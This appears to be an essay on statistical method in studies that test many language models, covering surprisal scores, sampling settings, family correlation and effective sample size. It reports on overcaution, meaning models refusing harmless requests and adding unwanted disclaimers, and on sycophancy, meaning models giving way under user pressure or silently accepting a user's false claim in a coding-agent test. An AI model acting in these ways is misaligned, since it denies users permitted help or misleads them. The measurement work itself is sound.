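With 105 models, 96 prompts and eight repeats, the full design has 80,640 cells, where a cell is a single answer. Parikh ran 78,708 of them. The shortfall of 1,932 equals the number of cells that the three withdrawn models missed. In July, each of these models had answered each of the original 31 prompts four times. Each missed the other four repeats of those prompts and all eight repeats of the 65 prompts that Parikh added later, a total of 644 cells per model.

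The three are probably Claude 3 Haiku, Granite 4.1 8B and Hermes 4 70B. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (Parikh, 2026), a companion study with almost the same fleet, lists these as the models retired before October. Their confidence intervals in the census are about twice as wide as those of models with similar scores. Hermes 4 70B nevertheless ranks second in the fleet, apparently based on 124 answers, while most models have 768.

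Another 360 answers, or 0.5% of those collected, were invalid. Parikh rejected replies of more than 15 words, stray formatting codes, single letters and bare acknowledgements such as "Okay." Some reasoning models also used up their limit of 1,024 tokens (word fragments) before answering. The median model had no failures, but DeepSeek R1 failed on 7.8% of its cells, and Step 3.7 Flash, WizardLM-2 and Qwen3.5 9B failed on about 7% each. By these percentages, the four models account for roughly three fifths of the invalid answers.

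The 78,348 valid answers fill 97% of the design, and the three withdrawn models account for 84% of the gaps.

### Answer-choice surprisal

Parikh scores each model by how unlikely its answers are, judging by what all the other models said. For one answer *a* to one prompt, the answer-choice surprisal is

s(a) = −log₂[(count(a) + 1) / (N + V)]

- count(*a*) is the number of times the other models gave that word.
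- *N* is the total number of answers from the other models to that prompt.
- *V* is the number of different words that occur in their answers or in those of the model being scored.

Without the 1 added to the count and the *V* added to the total, a word that no other model gave would have zero probability and infinite surprisal. A model's score is its average surprisal over all its valid answers, in bits. A score one bit higher means the answers are, on average, half as likely.

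Suppose three other models each name a tree four times and together produce ten oaks and two maples. The model being scored answers oak three times and willow once. *N* is 12 and *V* is 3, so each oak scores −log₂(11/15), or 0.45 bits, and the willow scores −log₂(1/15), or 3.91 bits. The average is 1.31 bits.

Adding a fourth model that answers willow all four times raises *N* to 16, so each oak scores 0.79 bits and the willow only 1.93. The scored model's average drops to 1.07 bits, although its answers have not changed. A score in bits therefore depends on the fleet, and a tester cannot compare scores from different fleets.

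In the real census, a word that no other model gave scores nearly 10 bits, because the pool for each prompt holds about 830 answers. "Oak" scores about 0.1. A few rare words can therefore dominate a model's score. Microsoft's Phi-4 has the highest score, 5.30 bits, and 32% of its answers were unique to it. Those answers contribute roughly 3 of the 5.30 bits. Claude Opus 4.5 has the lowest score, 1.00, and almost none of its answers were unique.

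### Whether the ranking depends on the roster

The score necessarily depends on the roster. To test whether the order of the models does too, Parikh scored the same answers against different reference pools. The rank correlations below compare each new order with the published one, and a value of 1 means the two orders are identical.

| Reference pool | Result |
|---|---|
| All models outside the scored model's own family | Rank correlation 0.993 |
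| One random model per family, 200 draws | Same top three and same last model in every draw |
| 15 random models, 200 draws | Top three hold; Opus 4.5 has a median rank of 105 |
| Equal numbers from three release periods | Rank correlation 0.986 |

Removing a model's relatives from the pool matters most for OpenAI's GPT models, the largest family, with 16 members. GPT-5.6 Sol gains 0.16 bits and moves from 25th to 17th place when the other GPT models are removed. In the published ranking, those models made GPT-5.6 Sol's answers look more common than they were among models from other families.

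Every check in the table reuses each model's 768 answers, so none can show whether other prompts would have put the models in the same order. To examine this, Parikh split the 96 categories at random into two halves and ranked the models on each. Over 50 splits, the median correlation between the two rankings was 0.87. A ranking based on half the categories is less reliable than one based on all of them. The Spearman–Brown formula, 2*r*/(1 + *r*), corrects for this and gives an expected correlation of 0.93 between two complete sets of 96 prompts.

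Much of that correlation comes from the models at the extremes. The 51 models in places 50 to 100 all lie within 0.37 bits of each other, about the width of a single model's 90% interval. Five models share a score of 1.35. The ranking is good evidence that Phi-4 is unusual and Opus 4.5 is conventional, but the difference between 65th and 80th place means very little.

Since the data span July to early October, the models might also have changed. Parikh compared the July and autumn answers to the 31 original prompts from the 41 original models still on sale. He measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 bits for identical distributions and 1 bit for distributions with no word in common. It averaged 0.031 bits per category between the two periods and 0.028 between random halves of the same data. The most common answer changed in only two categories, from sapphire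 to diamond for gemstones and from ant to butterfly for insects.

The models as a group therefore hardly changed. A change in one model could still have gone unnoticed, because each model supplies only about one in 41 of the pooled answers.

Adding models and prompts had a larger effect than time did. The rankings of the 44 shared models in the second and third versions of the census correlate at 0.89. Claude Sonnet 5 was the most conventional of the 44, with 1.05 bits, but in the larger set it scored 1.19 and ranked 97th of 105. This shift combines the effects of 61 new models, 65 new prompts and extra repeats, so it does not isolate the effect of the append-only roster.

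### What the requested settings did

Parikh requested a temperature of 1.0 from every model. A model that varies its answers more will produce rare words more often, so part of a high score could come from the sampling rather than the model's preferences. To separate the two, Parikh ran the whole battery again at temperature 0, where a model should give its most likely answer every time.

The request took effect on only 58 of the 105 routes (a route is one model as reached through the gateway). Outputs from the other 47, which included every Claude model and every GPT model from GPT-5 on, varied as much as before, so for those models the second run was just another set of repeats.

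The figure of 58 may be somewhat too low. Parikh counted a route as compliant if the number of different words, divided by the number of answers, fell by at least 0.05 over four repeats. With four answers, that ratio cannot go below 0.25. Opus 4.5 gives about 1.2 different words in eight answers, so its ratio over four can hardly exceed 0.30. That leaves little or no room for a drop of 0.05, so the rule could barely detect compliance.

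Where the setting worked, it changed the ranking a good deal, and the two rankings correlate at 0.79. WizardLM-2 dropped by 2.11 bits to 0.94, from fifth place to last, so its unusual answers came mostly from wide sampling. Hermes 4 70B dropped by 1.85 bits. Phi-4 lost 1.98 bits but still came first, so its most likely answers are themselves unusual.

For routes that ignore the temperature, Parikh used a substitute that needs no new data, scoring only each model's most frequent answer in each category. This ranking correlates at 0.90 with the original. Claude Fable 5 scores 1.81 bits on this measure and Claude Sonnet 5 scores 1.08, so the difference between these two Anthropic models lies in the answers they favour. Fable 5 repeatedly names gouda as a cheese and mustard as a condiment, while the usual answers are cheddar and ketchup.

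Reasoning also had a large effect. The census left each route at its default reasoning setting, although Parikh's overview of the batteries describes them as running with reasoning off wherever a model allows it. Across the 25 models whose reasoning can be turned off, the average score was 1.54 bits at the default setting and 2.10 with reasoning off, and 22 of them gave more conventional answers at the default.

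The difference of 0.56 bits is larger than the gap between 50th and 100th place, so a provider could move a model past half the models by changing its default, without retraining it. Parikh therefore presents the scorecard as a measurement of the models as served, with their providers' default sampling and reasoning settings.

### Why 5,460 pair tests found nothing

If two models often choose the same unusual word, they may share training data or a common ancestor. Parikh tested each of the 5,460 pairs among the 105 models for such a link, correcting for the number of tests.

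The simplest version of the test counted shared rare answers and flagged 259 pairs. But some models give something other than the most common answer much more often than others do, and two such models will often share rare answers for that reason alone. For example, 91% of the condiment answers other than ketchup are mustard, so two models that don't answer ketchup will usually agree.

After adjusting for how often each model avoids the top answer, Parikh flagged 515 pairs, led by pairs from the same family. Models also differ in how far from the top answer they go. Of Opus 4.5's distinct alternatives, 82% are the second or third most common word, compared with 18% for Phi-4. After Parikh also adjusted for this difference, no pair remained significant.

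The July version covered 946 pairs and also found no significant pairs, which looked like evidence that no two models had a special affinity. The third version attributes the same result to a lack of statistical power. Two models share only a handful of rare answers across 96 categories, and with 5,460 tests, a single real link would need a p-value of about 0.00001 to survive the correction.

Pooling the pairs by family solves this problem, because the 16 GPT models alone provide 120 pairs. For each pair, Parikh added up the matches on words other than the top answer, giving rarer words more weight. The statistic *D*, which is the average sum for pairs from the same family minus the average for pairs from different families, was 6.01.

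To find out how much of that the two habits explain, Parikh redrew the words at random 1,000 times, keeping each answer in its band (top answer, second or third, or deeper). The simulated *D* averaged 2.66 with a standard deviation of 0.04, far below the real value. The closest match was a relative for 56 of the 93 models with relatives in the fleet, compared with 43 expected from the simulation. Models from one family share particular rare words, though no single pair has enough data to prove it.

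### The trend across releases

The July version reported that newer models give more conventional answers in the Claude, GPT, Qwen and Grok lineages, but that this trend reversed in the latest Claude and GPT flagships. The larger set of models weakened this finding.

A lineage ordered by release date mixes model tiers. Claude's begins with Claude 3 Haiku, a small model that scores 2.29 bits, and continues with much larger ones, so a fall in the score could come from size as easily as from date. Parikh therefore separated small models from flagships and followed each tier on its own. Across the six major providers, the rank correlation between release order and score was −0.12, with a p-value of 0.42, so the trend could easily be chance.

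Within a single tier, scores still tend to fall with successive releases in four lineages. The correlation is −0.89 for Gemini Flash, −0.70 for the flagship Qwen models, −0.60 for Grok and −0.47 for GPT. Scores tend to rise for the Claude flagships, with a correlation of +0.40. Across the seven Opus models, scores start at 1.32 bits, fall to 1.00 with Opus 4.5, rise to 1.67 with Opus 5 and end at 1.35.

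Without Claude, the correlation is −0.42 when tiers are mixed and −0.40 when they are separated, so separating them matters mainly because of Claude. Parikh warns that the decision to leave Claude out was made after the data had been seen, and interprets the result as a decline in four of six lineages and a reversal in one.

A developer's models can differ substantially between releases. DeepSeek v3-0324 scores 1.61 bits and v3.2 scores 3.23, although both descend from the same base model. Their most frequent answers differ in 40 of the 96 categories. An earlier check with both models on the same host found the same difference, so Parikh attributes it to the training that followed the base model.

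Open training records point to the same stage. Parikh scored successive checkpoints of OLMo 3.1 32B, a model whose developers publish each step. The base model scored 5.88 bits. The score fell to 2.44 after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, and to 2.15 after the later stages. Part of the first drop occurred because the model was learning to answer questions at all. Base models already rank the fleet's favourite answer first among the common candidates in 56% to 68% of categories.

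### The companion batteries

Parikh's tag-question study shows that testing many models with a single wording can miss the effect of the wording itself. Its October version asked 106 models about the same 20 decisions in three wordings and measured how adding "right?" changed agreement compared with a neutral question.

| Neutral question | Agreement with it | Average effect of "right?" | Models significantly lower / higher |
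|---|---|---|---|
| "Is Luna the better choice?" | 48% | −7.1 points | 35 / 8 |
| The same, with both names listed | 31% | −1.4 points | 14 / 12 |
| "Should I go with Luna?" | 71% | −17.0 points | 81 / 0 |

A researcher using the first wording would report that a third of the models resist the tag, while one using the third wording would report that more than three quarters do. Most of the difference comes from the neutral question, since agreement has more room to fall when it starts higher. Replacing "right?" with "maybe?" avoids the neutral question and raised agreement in at least 102 models under every wording.

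When Parikh repeated part of the test on 91 models, their order barely changed, with a rank correlation of 0.93. But 22 of them switched between significant and not significant, so counts of significant models are much less stable than the ranking. Parikh also notes that the real sample size for the claim about releases is the number of families, not 106.

*Conduct Under Pressure* (Parikh, 2026) tested how 60 models from 13 developers behaved under pressure from a user, with nine four-turn scenes and two repeats per scene. Newer models gave way less often. Six behaviours differed by developer on the first three scenes, and four of them did so again on six new scenes for which Parikh had written down predictions beforehand.

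The number of models per developer limits these comparisons. When Parikh shuffled the developers' names at random, "developer" still explained about 16% of the differences between models on average. An observed share had to exceed 26% to 28% to stand out from chance. On the new scenes, developer explained 44% of the differences in how often models gave way, but removing one scene, about leaving nursing school, lowered this to 30%. By then, six of the 60 models were also no longer usable and four others had joined.

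The smallest test battery covers coding agents, which are models that edit files and run commands on their own. Parikh ran 14 configurations three times through each of six scenarios, where a configuration is a model combined with the software that operates it. If an agent behaves well in all three runs of a scenario, its true rate of bad behaviour could still be as high as 63% (the 95% upper confidence limit).

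Comparisons between configurations are just as uncertain. Gemini 3.5 Flash silently accepted a user's false claim in three of six replies when it ran in Google's own software, and in all six when it ran in OpenCode. Parikh concludes that the software is part of the behaviour. That may be true, but these replies are weak evidence for it, since Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.18.

The agent runs cost about two dollars per configuration. The median of three cents per model in Parikh's overview applies only to the batteries run through an API. The tag-question study reports a cost of about a dollar. The July census also cost roughly a dollar per model, for about 120 calls. At that rate, the 768 calls of the third version would cost about six dollars per model, or about 650 dollars for all the models.

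Parikh used Claude models, which are among those tested, to help run the census, build the analysis and edit the text. Parikh discloses this and takes responsibility for the method and the argument. Exact matching limits how far the scoring could favour Claude models, and anyone can recompute the results from the public transcripts.

The conduct study is more exposed to bias, because its transcripts were labelled by two Claude models, two Google models and two OpenAI models, and all three developers' products were also under test. Parikh therefore recalculated the labels without each developer's own models. Every difference between developers remained. Without the Claude coders, developer explained 57% of the variation in how often models name the user's feelings, down from 59%.

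## Two studies of 25 models, and what they can say about architecture

A tester with room for 25 models can choose one from each of as many developers as possible, or several sizes and generations from each of a few developers. Two studies from 2026 made opposite choices. Contreras gave a questionnaire to 25 models from 17 developers. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso had 25 models from seven developers play strategic games and recorded 826,990 decisions.

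| Developer | Models in Contreras's fleet | Models in Affonso's fleet |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 4 | 8 |
| Anthropic | 3 | 6 |
| Google | 3 | 6 |
| DeepSeek | 2 | 2 |
| Developers with a single model | 13 | 3 |

### Choosing the 25

Contreras picked models to cover several sizes, five countries, open and closed weights, general-purpose and reasoning models, and different designs. Before collecting data, Contreras publicly registered a plan to exclude any model that refused more than 40% of the questions, gave the same answer every time to more than 60% of them, or became unavailable through its API during the study. No model met any of these conditions.

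The final roster still differs from the registered one. Contreras dropped Falcon 3 10B, K-EXAONE and Step-3.5-Flash because they were difficult to access, and added two OpenAI models and one Google model to complete the range of sizes from those developers. Each dropped model was its developer's only one in the fleet, so the change left the fleet with three fewer developers and more models from OpenAI and Google.

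Some of the model names in the study are also imprecise. The model listed as "Gemini 3.1 Flash" has the identifier `gemini-3.1-flash-lite-preview`, and "Nova 2 Pro" is `amazon.nova-pro-v1:0`. About 80% of the answers from "DeepSeek R1" came through the alias `deepseek-reasoner`, which doesn't name a version, and the rest came from Microsoft's Azure.

Affonso's 25 models include several generations and price levels from the three largest developers, and cost shaped the study's design. Sixteen mostly cheap models played each other, themselves and fixed strategies, with five trials planned for each combination. Nine frontier models, which cost 10 to 30 times as much per trial, played only the fixed strategies, once per combination. The whole study cost 1,950 dollars. Anthropic's models accounted for 18% of the trials and 53% of the cost.

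Affonso planned about 54,560 trials for the 16 cheaper models, but the study's catalogue lists 47,969. Affonso excluded trials in which the software could not read the model's choice, fewer than 1% of the total. Two of the 25 entries repeat models already in the study, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with extended reasoning switched on. Affonso registered no directional hypotheses and ran no formal tests of differences between developers, judging two to eight models per developer to be too few.

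### Separating size and generation from developer

The 38 games include auctions, bargaining, trust games and several versions of the prisoner's dilemma. In the standard version, two players who cooperate get 3 points each and two who defect get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets nothing. Most games last ten rounds, and the model sees the full history before each choice. The options are labelled with neutral letters so that the words "cooperate" and "defect" cannot influence the choice.

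In ten games about cooperation, the models' average rates of cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. In coordination games, where both players gain by making matching choices, the rates ranged only from 62% to 85%. Affonso measures this contrast with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean, which is 0.06 for coordination. For cooperation, it is 0.52 when calculated from the published rates. Even a small set of models can establish a difference that large between two kinds of behaviour, at least for those models.

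Having several models per developer pays off when they are sorted by size and release:

| Product line | Cooperation rate, oldest model to newest |
|---|---|
| OpenAI Mini | GPT-4o 50.3%, GPT-4.1 38.5%, GPT-5 6.3% |
| OpenAI Nano | GPT-4.1 15.1%, GPT-5 1.5% |
| OpenAI full-size | GPT-4.1 53.7%, GPT-5.3 23.0%, GPT-5.4 48.4% |
| Google Flash | Gemini 2.0 8.3%, Gemini 2.5 28.5%, Gemini 3 56.8% |
| Google Pro | Gemini 3 56.2%, Gemini 3.1 35.7% |

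Affonso reports that OpenAI's cooperation fell from 50.3% to 1.5% over four generations while Google's rose from 8.3% to 56.8%. The OpenAI figures compare a Mini model with a Nano model, so the drop could reflect size as well as generation. Within the GPT-4.1 generation alone, cooperation falls from 53.7% to 38.5% to 15.1% as the models get smaller. Cooperation does decline with each release in both of OpenAI's small lines, but in the full-size models it falls and then mostly recovers. Google's cooperation rises in the Flash line, but its newest Pro model's rate is about 20 percentage points lower than the previous Pro model's.

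None of this would have been visible with only one OpenAI model in the fleet. OpenAI would have ranked above most of the fleet if that model had been GPT-4.1, and last if it had been GPT-5 Nano.

Affonso also warns that a company upgrading from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini would get a model that defects 33 times as often. But 33 is the ratio of GPT-4o Mini's cooperation rate to GPT-5 Nano's. With the upgrade to GPT-5 Mini, defection rises from about 50% to 94%.

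The split design causes a bigger problem for comparisons between cheap and expensive models. Affonso reports a 30-point gap in cooperation between Anthropic's Haiku models and its frontier models, and suggests that cooperation grows with capability. But the two groups faced different opponents, and these models mostly cooperate with opponents who have just cooperated. After an opponent cooperated, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 93% of the time and Haiku 4.5 69%. After an opponent defected, both cooperated about 5% of the time. Opus's opponents had cooperated in 72% of the preceding rounds, compared with 50% for Haiku's.

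If Haiku had met as much cooperation as Opus did, its own cooperation rate after the first round would have been about 51% instead of 37%, and the gap between the two models would have been 17 points instead of 32. This adjustment is rough because some of the fixed strategies copy the model's last move, so a model that cooperates more also makes those opponents cooperate more. Still, much of the gap may come from the opponents.

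Comparisons within one half of the design avoid this problem. In the last round of a ten-round game, when nobody can punish a defection, Opus 4.6 cooperated 57% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro never did. Both were among the nine frontier models and played against the same set of fixed strategies. Each figure comes from only about 60 to 70 games, but a difference of 57 points is far too large for sampling error to explain.

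### How well 17 or seven developers measure the spread

Affonso calls the developer's identity the "dominant predictor" of cooperation. To support that claim for commercial models in general, a study has to estimate how much developers differ, and the number of developers in the study limits how precise that estimate can be.

In the simplest case, the tester has one precisely measured average per developer, and these averages are independent draws from a normal distribution. The chi-square interval for a standard deviation, used earlier for repeats, then applies with degrees of freedom equal to the number of developers minus one. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 1.5 times the estimate with 17 developers, and from 0.64 to 2.2 times with seven.

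The spread among models from the same developer also has an interval, with degrees of freedom equal to the number of models minus the number of developers. The deep fleet has fewer developers, so it gives a more precise estimate of this spread. The table assumes the spread is the same at every developer.

| Fleet of 25 | Interval for the spread between developers | Interval for the spread within developers |
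|---|---|---|
| 17 developers (Contreras) | 0.74 to 1.5 times the estimate | 0.68 to 1.9 times |
| 7 developers (Affonso) | 0.64 to 2.2 times | 0.76 to 1.5 times |
| 13 developers, all but one with two models | 0.72 to 1.7 times | 0.72 to 1.7 times |

Affonso's published rates illustrate the first column. The plain averages for the seven developers range from 19.9% for Meta to 60.2% for Anthropic. (Affonso's own table gives slightly lower averages for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.) Their standard deviation is 13 points, so the interval for the true spread runs from about 8.5 to 29 points. Ten times as many games, like extra prompts, would barely narrow this interval.

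Even that interval is too optimistic, because the seven developer averages are themselves imprecise. Models from the same developer vary with a standard deviation of about 18 points, and Meta, Mistral and Alibaba have only one model each. If developers did not differ at all, this variation alone would give the seven averages a standard deviation of about 14 points, slightly more than the observed 13.

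The evidence for Affonso's claim is somewhat stronger when developers with more models get more weight. Developer accounts for 40% of the variation in the 25 cooperation rates, but a grouping with no real effect would account for 25% on average. An F-test gives a p-value of about 0.12. Without Anthropic's models, developer accounts for 11% of the variation among the remaining 19, less than the 28% expected by chance.

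The firmer finding is therefore about one developer, Anthropic, whose four frontier models all cooperated between 69.0% and 71.5% of the time. OpenAI's eight models ranged from 1.5% to 53.7%. Affonso's analysis of the text that models wrote while deciding supports this finding. Texts from different developers were 1.33 times as far apart as texts from the same developer, but this ratio fell to 1.0 when Anthropic was excluded.

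Contreras's fleet would estimate the spread between developers better only if each developer's average were precise, but 13 of the 17 developers have only one model in the fleet. Its practical advantage is that no developer dominates it. Leaving out OpenAI removes four of Contreras's models but eight of Affonso's.

### A correlation from 25 models

Contreras studied whether models' descriptions of themselves predict how they behave. Earlier studies had found little connection, but they used personality tests written for people. Contreras wrote 300 new questions about habits typical of language models, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unwanted disclaimers, and asked every model each one 30 times. The answers to 100 of the agree-or-disagree statements formed five scales, which Contreras named responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity.

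To measure behaviour, Contreras sent each model 20 everyday requests, five times each, and collected 2,500 replies. The requests included a question about when the Roman Empire fell and a message from a user planning to boil an expensive steak. A group of 151 paid raters scored 300 of the replies for the same five traits. Three language models scored all 2,500, though none scored replies from its own developer's models.

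The self-descriptions were very stable. When Contreras scored the first 15 runs and the last 15 separately, the two sets of model scores correlated at 0.965 or higher on every scale, so more runs would have added almost nothing. The question about behaviour depends on a correlation across models, and the study has 25 data points for that.

The standard interval for a correlation *r* uses Fisher's transformation:

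z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)), with standard error 1/√(n − 3)

Here *n* is the number of independent models. If 25 models show a correlation of 0.5, *z* is 0.549 and its standard error is 1/√22, or 0.213. The 95% interval for *z* extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, from 0.131 to 0.967. Converted back to correlations, that is about 0.13 to 0.75, so the true relationship could be almost negligible or quite strong. With 100 independent models, the interval would narrow to between 0.34 and 0.63. Models from the same family add less information than independent ones, so the real interval for a set of commercial models is wider.

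Contreras computed intervals by resampling the 25 models instead, and got similarly wide ones. The last column below also adjusts for noise in the human ratings. The human scores are based on a median of 37 ratings per model, and raters disagreed a good deal, so even perfect self-descriptions could correlate with these scores at only 0.55 to 0.78, depending on the trait. Dividing the upper end of each interval by that trait's maximum gives a rough upper limit for the correlation with noise-free ratings.

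| Trait | Correlation of self-report with human ratings | 95% interval | Upper limit after allowing for rating noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | −0.21 to 0.46 | 0.67 |
| Deference | −0.10 | −0.54 to 0.23 | 0.42 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.49 to 0.16 | 0.21 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.33 to 0.47 | 0.67 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | −0.18 to 0.70 | 1 |

Contreras concludes that self-report barely correlates with behaviour. The evidence is good for guardedness, where raters agreed most and the data rule out a strong positive relationship. It is also reasonably good for the average of the five correlations, which is 0.09 with an interval from −0.07 to 0.18. This average is more precise than any single correlation because errors on different traits partly cancel. The correlation between human raters and model judges was much higher, averaging 0.51, so the models did differ in ways that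 observers could see.

The evidence is weaker for responsiveness and boldness taken separately. Contreras describes the corrected correlations for these traits as near zero or small, but a sample of 25 models is too small to rule out a correlation of 0.6 with noise-free ratings.

Verbosity, the one apparent exception, shows how much a single model can affect the results in a sample this small. GPT-5.4 Nano's self-reported verbosity was 3.7 standard deviations below the average, far lower than any other model's, and human raters also scored it lowest. In the study's table of standardised scores, the correlation for verbosity is 0.35, slightly below the main result of 0.40. Leaving out GPT-5.4 Nano lowers the 0.35 to 0.11.

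Contreras also correlated self-report with the ratings separately for each of the 20 requests. For verbosity, the average correlation was 0.22, with a p-value of 0.008. But that test treats the requests as the sample, and all 20 include the same unusual model. Contreras estimates that confirming a true correlation of 0.40 would take about 50 models.

Self-reported responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with the language-model judges' ratings but only 0.18 with the human ratings. In studies that use language models as judges, checking the judges against self-reports would give false reassurance if both reflect an idea of good service that people do not share. The difference between the correlations has a p-value of 0.042, without correction for testing five traits, and Contreras calls it suggestive. An earlier version of the analysis presented stronger evidence, but it had failed to reverse the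 scores for some statements, and fixing this weakened the result.

The questionnaire format may also explain part of the gap. Contreras included 60 questions that described a situation and offered four replies to choose from. Scores from these questions were unrelated to scores from the agree-or-disagree statements on the same subjects, with an average correlation of −0.07. A model's self-description therefore depends on how the question is asked, and the study cannot show whether another format would predict behaviour better.

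### Architecture in a purchased fleet

Contreras's study includes two of the designs buyers hear about most. Most of its models are transformers, which compute each new word by drawing directly on all the text so far. AI21's Jamba Large 1.7 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super combine the transformer with Mamba, which instead keeps a fixed-size running summary of the text.

Contreras tested whether self-descriptions differed by region, size, underlying design (transformer or hybrid) and routing (dense or mixture-of-experts), and found no significant differences after correction. The test excluded groups with fewer than three models, so it must have left out the comparison between transformers and the two hybrids. The lack of a significant result is therefore not evidence about whether Mamba affects self-descriptions.

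The two hybrids also show why a comparison with only two models would have meant little. Their self-descriptions are similar on all five traits, but human raters scored Jamba's deference 1.5 standard deviations above average and Nemotron's 1.7 below. They scored Jamba's verbosity 1.5 below average and Nemotron's 1.6 above. Averaging the two hybrids would give scores close to the overall average on both traits, which would describe neither model.

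More hybrids from more developers would make the average steadier, but they would not separate design from developer. Jamba and Nemotron are each the only model from their developer in the fleet. Adding an ordinary transformer from each of the two developers would remove some of this confounding, but two products from one company usually differ in size, age and post-training as well. (Post-training is the stage that turns a model that predicts text into an assistant.)

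The comparison of 19 dense models with six mixture-of-experts models has larger groups but the same problem. Five of the six mixture-of-experts models came from developers with no dense model in the fleet. The sixth, GPT-OSS 120B, came from OpenAI, which also has dense models in the fleet, but it is the only one of OpenAI's four models with published weights. Contreras also had to infer some of the architecture labels from public reporting, and wrong labels would make any real difference harder to detect.

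### Training three designs on the same text

In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) avoided the confounding by training the models themselves. They compared a transformer with Mamba and with RWKV, a modern recurrent network. Both Mamba and RWKV process text in order and carry information forward.

For each design they trained six models from different random seeds, 18 in all. They used the same six seeds for all three designs, and parallel runs used the same passages of web text at the same steps. All the models used the same tokenizer, the component that splits text into word fragments, and trained for 4,000 steps, or about two billion tokens. They were similar in size, with 130 million parameters for Mamba, 160 million for the transformer and 169 million for RWKV. None went through post-training.

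Six models with the same design and data but different seeds show how much models differ by chance, which gives a baseline for judging differences between designs. Buyers of commercial models cannot make the same check, because developers normally sell only one finished version of a model.

Michaelov and colleagues saved each model at 73 points during training and measured the probability it gave to tens of thousands of words in sentences from the web. From step 80 onwards, the log-probabilities from any two models at the same step had a correlation of at least 0.93, whether or not the models shared a design.

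The three designs also went through the same phases of learning. Their predictions at first followed how common each word is, then depended more on which words usually follow the preceding four, and then changed more slowly. Across all the models in the study, including transformers that others had trained, three simple measures (word frequency, five-word sequences and similarity in meaning to the context) explained up to 98% of the variation in the log-probabilities.

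This is good evidence that the choice among these three designs has little effect on the broad pattern of next-word prediction in small models. But a correlation across all words can be high even if two models differ on the few words that determine whether a reply flatters the user or refuses a request. The correlation was already 0.93 at step 80, only 2% of the way through training, when the models had learned little more than which words are common.

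Michaelov and colleagues name the small size of the Mamba and RWKV models as a limitation. They found the same phases in models of up to 12 billion parameters, but all the larger models were transformers, so they could compare designs only at small sizes. Differences between designs might appear only in larger models, or in tasks with long texts, where the fixed-size summary that Mamba and RWKV keep may lose details that a transformer can still look up. The test sentences were too short to show this loss.

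Commercial models have also gone through post-training, which can change a model's behaviour a great deal without changing its design. Parikh found this with two DeepSeek models built on the same base model. The controlled experiment stopped before post-training, so it cannot show whether the same post-training would affect a transformer and a Mamba model in the same way. To test that, researchers would need to put matched models of each design, again from several seeds, through identical post-training and then send them the kinds of prompts that Contreras and Affonso used.

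## How many independent models a fleet contains

A fleet of 40 models rarely provides 40 independent observations, because models from one developer usually share training data and methods, and sometimes a base model. The effective number of models is the number of independent models that would give as much information as the related models tested. This number depends on the behaviour being measured, since two related models may flatter users equally often but write answers of very different lengths.

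### The design effect for families

The design effect, which measured the cost of reworded prompts, also applies to related models. For *n* models in equal families of *m*, the effective number is

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here *ρ* is the correlation between two models from the same family. In the additive model it equals Var(*F*) / (Var(*F*) + Var(*M*)), the share of between-model variance that comes from differences between families.

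A fleet of 40 models might contain eight families of five. If *ρ* is 0.2, the effective number is 40/1.8, or about 22. If *ρ* is 0.5, it is 40/3, or about 13. If the models in each family behave identically, *ρ* is 1 and the effective number is 40/5, or eight, the minimum under this statistical model.

Adding models from families already in the fleet raises the effective number only slightly. With *ρ* at 0.5, enlarging every family from five models to 20 raises it from 13 to 15. Spreading the original 40 models over 20 families of two would raise it to 27.

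Real families differ in size. If family *k* has m_k models and the tester takes a plain average of all the models, the formula becomes

n_eff = n² / (n + ρ Σ m_k(m_k − 1))

With *ρ* at 0.5, Contreras's 25 models are equivalent to about 16 independent models, and Affonso's 25 to about seven. If *ρ* were 1, Affonso's fleet would be equivalent to only 4.4. That is fewer than its seven developers because a plain average gives OpenAI eight times the weight of Meta.

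The tester also has to estimate *ρ*, and the estimate is poor when there are only a few families. A standard analysis of variance on Affonso's cooperation rates gives 0.24, with a 95% interval from 0 to about 0.75. For cooperation, the 25 models could therefore be equivalent to anywhere from five or six independent models to the full 25.

### Correlation across families

These formulas assume that different families are independent. Suppose instead that two models from different families have a correlation of ρ_b, and two from the same family a correlation of ρ_w. For equal families, the effective number is then

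n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ_w + (n − m)ρ_b)

If ρ_w is 0.5 and ρ_b is 0.1, the 40 models are equivalent to about six independent models, fewer than the number of families. Adding families could never raise the effective number of independent models above 1/ρ_b, which is ten.

How much shared training data matters depends on the claim. If all of today's commercial models learned a habit from the same web pages, the habit is part of their true average, which the tester can estimate without correction. The shared source becomes a problem when the claim extends to models with different training, such as those of the next decade. The tester can't measure the size of that problem from the fleet, because every model in it has the habit.

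Uneven links between developers are a problem even for a claim about today's market. Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's outputs, is one source of such links. Suppose three of the eight families imitate the same model so closely that they behave identically, and that the models within each family also behave identically. A plain average of the fleet is worth 4.6 independent models instead of eight.

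Testers may not know about these links. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the exam questions that both got wrong. Those questions made up about 22% of the 14,042 questions, so the match can hardly be a coincidence. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two models, and a tester sorting the fleet by developer would have put them in separate families.

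Most pairs are much less alike. Across 71 models with published HELM results, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. With three wrong options per question, random choice would give 33%. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the average was 42%, and random choice would give 13%.

Random choice is a low baseline for agreement because one wrong option is often more tempting than the others, and even unrelated models would tend to choose it. These rates of agreement therefore can't be used as ρ_b in the formula. The effect of a tempting option is part of the prompt effect *P*, which doesn't reduce the number of independent models behind a fleet average.

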